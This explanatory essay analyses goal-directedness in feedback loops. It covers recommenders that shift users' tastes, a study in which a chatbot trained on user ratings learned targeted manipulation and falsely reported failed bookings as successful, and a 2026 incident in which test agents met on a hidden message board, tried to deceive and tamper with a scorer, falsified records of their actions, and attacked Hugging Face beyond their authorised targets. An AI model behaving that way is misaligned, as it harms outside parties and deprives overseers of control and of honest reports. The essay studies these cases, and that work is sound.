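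The researchers also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article at the top of the page raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who found the top article interesting came back more often. The recommender learned to predict clicks. When the researchers used 20 recommenders and copied the most accurate every ten steps, accuracy rose faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left.

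Krueger and colleagues stress that they built this drift into the simulation, so their finding is only that the outer loop increased it. They also compared recommenders of equal accuracy, because more accurate ones might change their users more. Above 60 per cent accuracy, recommenders from the outer loop changed users more than the others, but at low accuracy they changed them less. Moving recommenders between audiences didn't noticeably reduce the drift in this simulation. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this case, because the audiences diverge and need different recommendations. That is plausible, but their explanation for the news site then lacks the check that supported it in the small tests.

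A company runs an outer loop of this kind when it tries several versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the best results. In the example with long videos, the errors of 4 and 2 on the first day would be 6 and 2 respectively, so a trial would favour 2. Once tastes had adapted, the errors would be 1 and 2, so a trial would favour 4. The engineers could pick the version that changes people without anyone intending or noticing it.

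### Recommenders that plan ahead

Some recommenders use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a long period, which gives them a direct incentive to change users' tastes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared such a recommender with a short-sighted one on simulated users. These users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the site to satisfy, and their choices were less random with some tastes than with others.

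The table gives the total value of the items users chose, measured first by their tastes at the time, then by their original tastes, and then by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
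| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted one, from items that users with their original tastes would have valued at about nothing. The short-sighted recommender moved tastes in the same direction, though less far, so drift towards easily satisfied tastes does not by itself show that a recommender planned it.

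For the third row, Carroll and colleagues rewarded the recommender for items that would also suit the other two sets of tastes. This reduced engagement by 30 per cent, a loss they call slight. The method also requires somebody to decide which changes in taste are harmless. They use the changes under random recommendations to approximate natural changes, although a random feed influences people too. They chose a simulation in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to influence users. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much such undesirable influence occurs in practice.

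### Training on thumbs up

Chatbots have a similar loop, because users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or down and a company can train the next version on the ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this by training a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from other language models playing the users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the model had already had safety training.

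Two experiments by Williams and colleagues correspond to learning and steering. In the first, the user already wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rates a single reply. The chatbot learned to encourage such users because they rated encouragement highly, and it didn't have to change what they wanted. In the second, the user is undecided, and going ahead leads to a good experience and higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. The researchers concede that the second set-up is unrealistic.

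When only 2 per cent of the users in the first experiment rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and behaved well with everyone else. The researchers illustrated this with two conversations that differed only in the description of the user's character, and the model gave different advice in each. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, didn't detect this. Mixing in safety data helped little, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data.

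In a third experiment, the chatbot had a booking tool that failed, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lies stopped, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking instead. Finding a new route to high ratings when one is blocked is good evidence that something in the loop is aiming at them. But the new route appeared during further training, so this is evidence about the training process more than about the finished chatbot. The chatbot's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter. It nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its replies.

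They ran no experiments with real users, but a public case followed within months. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and down. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. That was an early assessment, and the page reports no experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

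A second feedback loop then led OpenAI to release the update. Before a launch, OpenAI tries a new model on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences and how much they use it. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went by the users' response. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

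Experiments with people support part of this account. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants preferred and trusted sycophantic models, and using one made them more inclined to return, even though such models could worsen their judgement. A company that trains on ratings or return visits would therefore have an incentive to make its models more sycophantic.

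### How strongly real users respond

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this got a higher share of positive ratings than usual. So did those in which a user's picture of reality seemed to have become distorted, but the share was well below normal when users' value judgements or actions had become distorted. Training on these ratings could therefore discourage some of the harm, whereas the simulated users of 2024 rewarded it. However, the ratings don't show that the distortion caused the low scores, because they cover whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

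Attitudes may also move less than the simulations assume. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 American election. They spent much less time on the sites, but their political polarisation didn't change significantly. But three months is a short time, and political attitudes may be harder to shift than a taste for long videos. The experiment also changed only the participants' feeds, not those of everyone they knew.

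Older observational evidence is mixed. Krueger and colleagues cite a study of 50,000 American internet users in which social media and search engines were associated with more exposure to opposing views, but also with greater ideological distance between users. Another study they cite found that the range of items a recommender offers narrows over time, though people's tastes may not have narrowed with it.

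Companies can also deliberately weaken the loop. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chat system in public use, found that models trained to predict thumbs up were unsuitable as a direct training target. People often gave no rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and then rated the final answer, so the predictor scored long answers above questions. They also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when compliments and thanks are common, so it gave flattery high scores. The developers kept these predictions only as extra scores for ranking sample replies, which reduced the effect of users' ratings on the next version of the model (the "gain" in control theory).

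### What the loop is for

Identifying a recommender's goal requires knowing its loss function, how it searches for a low loss, and what it can affect while searching. The loss function is easy to identify because it is written down, but it isn't enough on its own, since the same squared error led to a prediction of 2 or of 4. Ordinary retraining fits the system to the users it has, and any drift in those users is a by-product. Calling the drift itself a goal requires evidence that the system would behave differently if the drift stopped lowering the loss.

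The training process is a better candidate when such evidence exists. In the prisoner's dilemma test, most of the cooperation disappeared once learners no longer benefited from their own earlier moves. So we can reasonably say that the population and its selection rule together favoured future reward, but not that each learner was planning for it. A frozen model can't adapt in this way, but a recommender that engineers retrain every day is frozen only between updates.

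OpenAI's metric could explain why it launched the GPT-4o update, since favourable results from users decided the launch. But the company withdrew the update soon afterwards, which suggests that the ratings were a means to something else. OpenAI says that it builds its models for its users and that it is responsible for interpreting their feedback correctly. The withdrawal would also fit a company that cares about approval over months instead of days, because user feedback was among the signals it was watching that weekend. Distinguishing between concern for users and concern for their long-term approval would require a case in which users remained happy with a model that the company knew to be bad for them.

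Much of the drift can still reasonably be described as serving no goal at all. The short-sighted recommender in the 2022 simulation changed people's tastes without any incentive to do so, just by showing them what they were most likely to choose. A company could test whether training on a real platform also rewards changing users' tastes by training each group's recommender only on clicks from a separate group, so that no recommender would be rewarded for changing its own audience. If users then drifted less, the ordinary training had probably been selecting for the drift. The two groups would have to stay similar, though, or the recommenders would just make worse recommendations, which may be what happened on the simulated news site.

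## Language-model agents with tools and shared messages

A recommender's effect on its users feeds back into it through retraining, over days or weeks. A language model with tools receives the effects of its output within seconds, without any change to its weights, the numbers it acquired in training.

By itself, a language model only takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Programmers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in another program, which they call a harness. The harness gives the model a text that describes a task and some tools. If the model's continuation contains a request to run a command or open a file, the harness does so, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Let w be the weights, hₜ the text at step t, aₜ what the model writes and oₜ what comes back. Then

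aₜ ~ π(hₜ; w) and hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + aₜ + oₜ,

where ~ means that the model draws its continuation at random from the probabilities its policy π gives, and + joins pieces of text. Only h changes during a run. Whatever the agent learns along the way is in that text, or in files that it writes and later reads back.

Suppose somebody asks such an agent to make a web page load in under one second and gives it a tool that times the page. The page takes 0.4 seconds plus 0.2 seconds for each of its eight pictures, or 2 seconds in all. The agent deletes a picture, sees the time fall to 1.8 seconds, and keeps deleting until two pictures remain and the page loads in 0.8 seconds. If a slower server then adds 0.3 seconds, the agent deletes another picture, but if the server speeds up, the agent doesn't restore any. By Powers's test, this loop controls only slowness. The missing pictures are a side effect, because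 nothing in the loop measures how many pictures remain.

It is less clear whose goal this is. The user set the one-second limit, the harness supplied the timer, and the model chose to delete pictures instead of compressing them. The text may also contribute. After five deletions, it contains five examples of deleting, which alone might make a sixth more likely from a model trained to continue texts. That would be positive feedback within a single run. An experimenter could test this by changing the record to show that the agent had compressed five pictures, with the same timings, and seeing whether it still deletes the next one. Fish and colleagues did something similar when they replaced the pricing models' notes.

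### Where to draw the line around a language-model agent

Two recent surveys include the loop in their definitions of an agent. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent as a "goal-directed closed-loop system" that perceives, keeps track of its task, reasons, acts and adapts to feedback. This definition excludes a single call to a model, as well as a script that does the same thing whatever happens. In practice, they say, an agent built on a large language model (LLM) consists of the model and its harness. Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, define an agent by the formula Agent = Loop(LLM + Harness).

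Neither account treats the weights alone as an agent. That seems right, since the same weights can take part in thousands of loops at once, each with a different task. But the surveys are less helpful about goals. Guo and colleagues treat the goal and the environment as conditions of a particular run, not as components of the agent. This works for the web page, where the user supplied the goal, but less well when an agent starts to pursue something that nobody asked for.

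Feng and colleagues also define an agent system, made up of a team of agents, their shared resources, the environment, the ways the agents coordinate and the state of the whole. They describe the environment as external but list it as an element of the system. Flint's optimizing systems also include everything involved. A system that contains its environment has nothing left to act on, so anyone who wants to call the group an agent has to exclude the environment.

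There are at least five candidates for the agent:

| Candidate | What it carries from one step to the next | What can change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Only themselves | More training |
| One run | The text so far | Tool results |
| A run with files and memory | Also notes, which may outlast the run | Also notes from earlier runs |
| A group of runs | Shared messages and files | A message from any member, or a change of members |
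| The developer, with its training and deployment | Data, test scores and staff decisions | A new aim, a bad result or an accident |

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, divide the loop by role instead. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. An "entity" sets the goals and uses a "system" to achieve them. The system senses its environment, decides and intervenes. If a company tests an agent, the company would be the entity, and the model and harness would be its system. But the entity and the system may overlap, and an entity may contain smaller entities with their own goals. If a run starts to set goals, it becomes an entity too. The division therefore helps only once we know where the goals come from.

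Their definition usefully allows for people to lose control without anything else gaining it. If an agent wrecks a test without achieving its goal, the testers have still lost control of the test.

### Fixed weights in a changed world

A language model with fixed weights can seem, during a run, to pass the test used with the mouse, which is whether an agent changes its policy when the effects of its actions change. Suppose somebody swaps the effects of its two commands, "keep" and "drop". The agent uses "keep", sees that the file has vanished, and uses "drop" for the rest of the run.

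Whether the agent's policy has changed depends on what counts as the policy. The rule that leads from the whole text to the next action is the same, because the weights are the same, but the rule for saving a file has changed. Kenton and colleagues look at changes that last for many runs, and over many runs two of the candidates differ. Without memory, the agent loses a hundred files in a hundred runs, because it has to discover the swap again each time. If it can keep a notes file between runs, it might lose only one. There is therefore a good case that the run with memory passes the test, but not that the weights do. That case depends on counting the notes as part of the agent. If we treat them as input to the model instead, we again find a single fixed rule, as with the thermostat that had a sensor on its water pipe.

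The experimenter also has to rule out obedience. If the tool prints a warning to use "drop" instead, an agent that does whatever it reads will switch too. To distinguish this agent from one that is trying to save files, the experimenter could undo the swap but leave the warning in place. The agent trying to save files would go back to "keep" after its first loss, while the obedient one would go on using "drop" and losing files. An agent may also fail the test just because it didn't notice the change, as often happened in *AdaExploreBench*.

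Measurements of goal-directedness need a similar caution. A scale that runs from 0 for random performance to 1 for full use of a model's abilities, like the 2025 one for language models, has the form

G = (s − s₀)/(s₁ − s₀),

where s is the model's score and s₀ and s₁ are the scores at the two ends. With s₀ = 10, s₁ = 60 and s = 40, G is 0.6. The number is always relative to a goal that the experimenter has chosen, so a low G may mean that the model was pursuing something else. If the task is impossible, s₁ equals s₀ and G has no value at all. A measure of directedness towards the assigned goal then reveals nothing about what the model does instead.

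### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

Something like this happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into one program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a place where they could leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

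The fullest account of what the agents were trying to achieve is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. They warn that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts.

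ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw. The agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. Within hours, they could work out the flag for any task. They then spent days on elaborate projects to deceive the scorer, the program that marks the test, instead of submitting the flags.

The agents had the right answers but weren't submitting them, because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check. According to METR, an agent could have got a perfect score just by submitting the flag. Someone who didn't know what the agents believed could easily conclude that they didn't want to pass.

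If we attribute this false belief to the agents, their behaviour makes sense as an attempt to get a passing mark. They tried to make the targets easier, learn how the scorer worked, and falsify the record of their own actions. An agent that wanted to solve its task honestly would have had no reason to do any of this. A wish to hide from people could explain falsifying the record, but Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their stated reasons for tampering concerned the automatic scorer. A simple experiment would be to tell new agents truthfully how the scorer works. If they want only a passing mark, they should submit the flag and do nothing else.

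### Answers or the scorer

The attack on Hugging Face looked at first like an attempt to steal the answers to the test, and Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the models were searching the company's datasets for them. A Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's own report told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

A month later, METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. The investigators had an AI system label the reason or reasons given by each of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

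| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target program to restart | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These numbers add up to 367, so the average agent had between three and four reasons, and the top two are nearly tied. We therefore can't identify a main motive from the counts alone. The AI system also chose a primary motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully and notes that the two motives are often hard to tell apart, since records of earlier attempts might also show how the scorer works.

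A better argument for METR's reading is that stolen answers would have been of little use to these agents. Many were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution, and the group could already work out the flags. They thought they still needed a way to get a flag past the scorer, and information about the scorer would have helped with that.

There is also a little evidence of the kind sought in the mouse experiments, which test whether an agent still wants something after it stops being useful. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the test's target programs. It assigned other agents to look for a connection, and they found none. The coordinator then seemed to lose interest in the attack, as one would expect if the attack was a means to something else. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, and METR acknowledges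 that it may have run out of budget.

All the other evidence about motive comes from what the agents wrote while reasoning. Powers had less evidence, because his subjects only moved a handle. But a model's written reasons may not cause what it does, as Williams and colleagues warned about their chatbot. A more convincing test would make one of the stated reasons no longer apply. For example, if agents learned that Hugging Face had records of earlier attempts but nothing about the scorer, those interested only in the scorer should leave.

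### Did the agents think it was a game?

Agents in a hacking test attack practice targets, so an agent could mistake a real company's computers for part of the exercise. Describing it as trying to break into a company would then be wrong. Its goal would be to solve the exercise, so telling it that the target was real should make it stop.

METR found little support for this explanation. It scanned 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that the agents knew their behaviour was unintended, and the agents often wrote that it was. One noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server, and METR saw no case of an agent concluding that Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. An agent could know that a target was forbidden and still think it was simulated. But a few agents held back in ways that would be odd if they believed this. One would not delete or restart Hugging Face's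 machines because of the "huge ethical risks". Another considered emailing the owner of a dataset, whom it described as a real researcher. It asked for permission on the message board and dropped the idea when another agent objected.

Such scruples rarely changed the agents' behavior much, and the agent that spared the machines continued to use its access. Some agents also wrongly thought that Hugging Face might host part of the scorer or the targets. That explains why they expected the attack to help, but the attack was still not part of the exercise. In the runs that METR describes, the goal "get a passing mark, by forbidden means if necessary" fits the agents' behavior better than "break into Hugging Face" or "solve the exercise".

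### A goal for the group

The simulated pricing programs gave no sign of accepting a loss so that the other could gain more. Some agents on the message board did accept such losses, running experiments that were likely to ruin their own results but would help the others learn about the scorer. For example, one agent proposed leaving behind small programs that would report on the scorer after an agent had handed in its work. That agent would have stopped running by then and could not benefit from the report.

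How much this shows depends on what the volunteers thought they were giving up. Let p be the chance that an agent would pass if it didn't volunteer, n the number of other agents its experiment would help, and g the increase in each one's chance of passing. An agent that cares only about its own mark will never volunteer if p is above zero, but it has no reason to refuse if p is zero, because it then has nothing to lose. An agent that cares equally about every agent's mark will volunteer whenever n·g is greater than p. If an experiment raises the chances of 300 agents by 1 percentage point each, n·g is 3, so this second agent should volunteer even if it would otherwise be sure to pass.

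Many of the volunteers believed that p was close to zero, because they had already seen their flag and thought the scorer would disqualify them for it. The agents that recruited them looked for agents with little budget left, and told at least one that it had nothing to lose. An agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed because its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero". The agent that had proposed the reporting programs deleted its own program minutes before submitting its work. It was considering an ambitious version, which it thought had less than a 5 per cent chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20 per cent chance of spoiling its result.

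The sacrifices are therefore weaker evidence of a shared goal than they first appear. The everyday sharing may be better evidence, because agents posted discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, and METR saw few attempts to trade favours and no agents that used the others' work without contributing. But posting a message takes little effort, and some agents may just have been doing as they were told. One that had promised to run a risky experiment reasoned that "we should obey collective".

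Another test for a group goal is whether it survives a change of members. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. That newcomer became the coordinator mentioned above, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that could be traced to it. A project could also lapse and resume under different agents. The reporting programs fell out of use after the first day, and the coordinator later found new agents to work on them. A description of the group's projects would explain this continuity better than a list of each run's goals.

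An accident then came close to testing this idea. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once for reasons METR could not determine. If the group had been pursuing its goal the way a thermostat pursues a temperature, other agents should have taken their places. To some extent they did, since a new coordinator was directing work by the next day, much of it aimed at OpenAI's own systems. But the attack on Hugging Face faded. It may have faded because it lost its coordinators or because it had turned up little about the scorer. Hugging Face also shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

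The agents' similarity also makes it hard to tell whether they shared a goal. Of 533 agents that were on the board as the attack grew, more than 90 per cent soon joined it. Nearly all of them were copies of one model with the same kind of task and the same news, so they may have acted alike without a collective purpose, as identical thermostats do when they all switch on on a cold evening. Some of the agents' shared habits did arise separately. For example, two agents set up personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, and METR believes that the second didn't get the idea from the first. But only about 20 per cent of the agents were taking part in the attack before one posted a method that worked, and most of the rest followed within hours. The board spread the method, but each agent may already have had the aim when it arrived.

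Running the same agents again with the board blocked would help separate these explanations. If each agent has the aim of deceiving the scorer on its own, that aim should remain, while the division of labour and the sacrifices should disappear. METR thinks that even a long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of what the group did. This is a reason to treat the group as one system when estimating what it can do, but a weaker reason to say that the group wanted something its members didn't.

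### The training that rewarded scores

OpenAI's technical report on the incident calls the models' actions unintended and a "byproduct" of trying to solve the evaluations, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls them "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The two descriptions are compatible if "solving" the evaluation means getting a passing mark and the assigned task was to use a particular flaw. But the attack itself was a means to an end, not a byproduct, because the agents worked on it for days and changed their methods when something blocked them. The outage on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents knocked out a service that OpenAI's research systems shared, was a byproduct. No agent needed the service to fail, and none would have tried harder to bring it down if it had stayed up.

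The goal itself may come from training. Reinforcement learning can reward a trick the developer didn't intend. OpenAI trained its research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Some of that training took place while an earlier message board existed, which OpenAI hadn't intended either. In May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. If agents that used the notes scored better, training would have made leaving notes more likely, much as population-based training favoured the cooperating learners that Krueger and colleagues studied.

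The agents worked hard to disguise their actions but didn't try to disguise their written reasoning, although a scorer that read the full transcript would have seen both. METR suggests that this could come from training, because OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise models for what they write in their reasoning. An agent trained this way would have learned to be careful about its actions but not its reasoning. METR also suggests that the agents may have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper.

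Neither report shows that training rewarded the behaviour, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how it arose. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether specific reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the research model's particular training wasn't necessary for joining in. METR doesn't say how many agents of each kind were running, so it's unclear how much more likely that training made an agent to join in.

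Even if the agents' goal is attributed to the training process, it should not also be attributed to OpenAI. In Chin and colleagues' terms, OpenAI was an entity with the goal of measuring what its models could do, and the test was its system, with a slow control loop. On 27 June, a monitoring tool picked up unusual activity, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but the advice at the time was that the test didn't have to stop. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, and then shut the test down. That response is evidence that the company did not want what the agents were doing. Although OpenAI had lost control of its test, nobody else had gained control of it, and the agents didn't get what they were after either, since by 13 July they had found no general way past the scorer they imagined.

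To attribute the goal to the training, someone would have to change the training and see whether the goal changes. METR could not even question the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI could still train two similar models, one with access to a shared board and one without, and give both impossible tasks. If only the model with the board looked for other agents, the board would be the likely cause. If both did, the cause would more likely be something their training had in common, such as a reward for passing regardless of how they did it.
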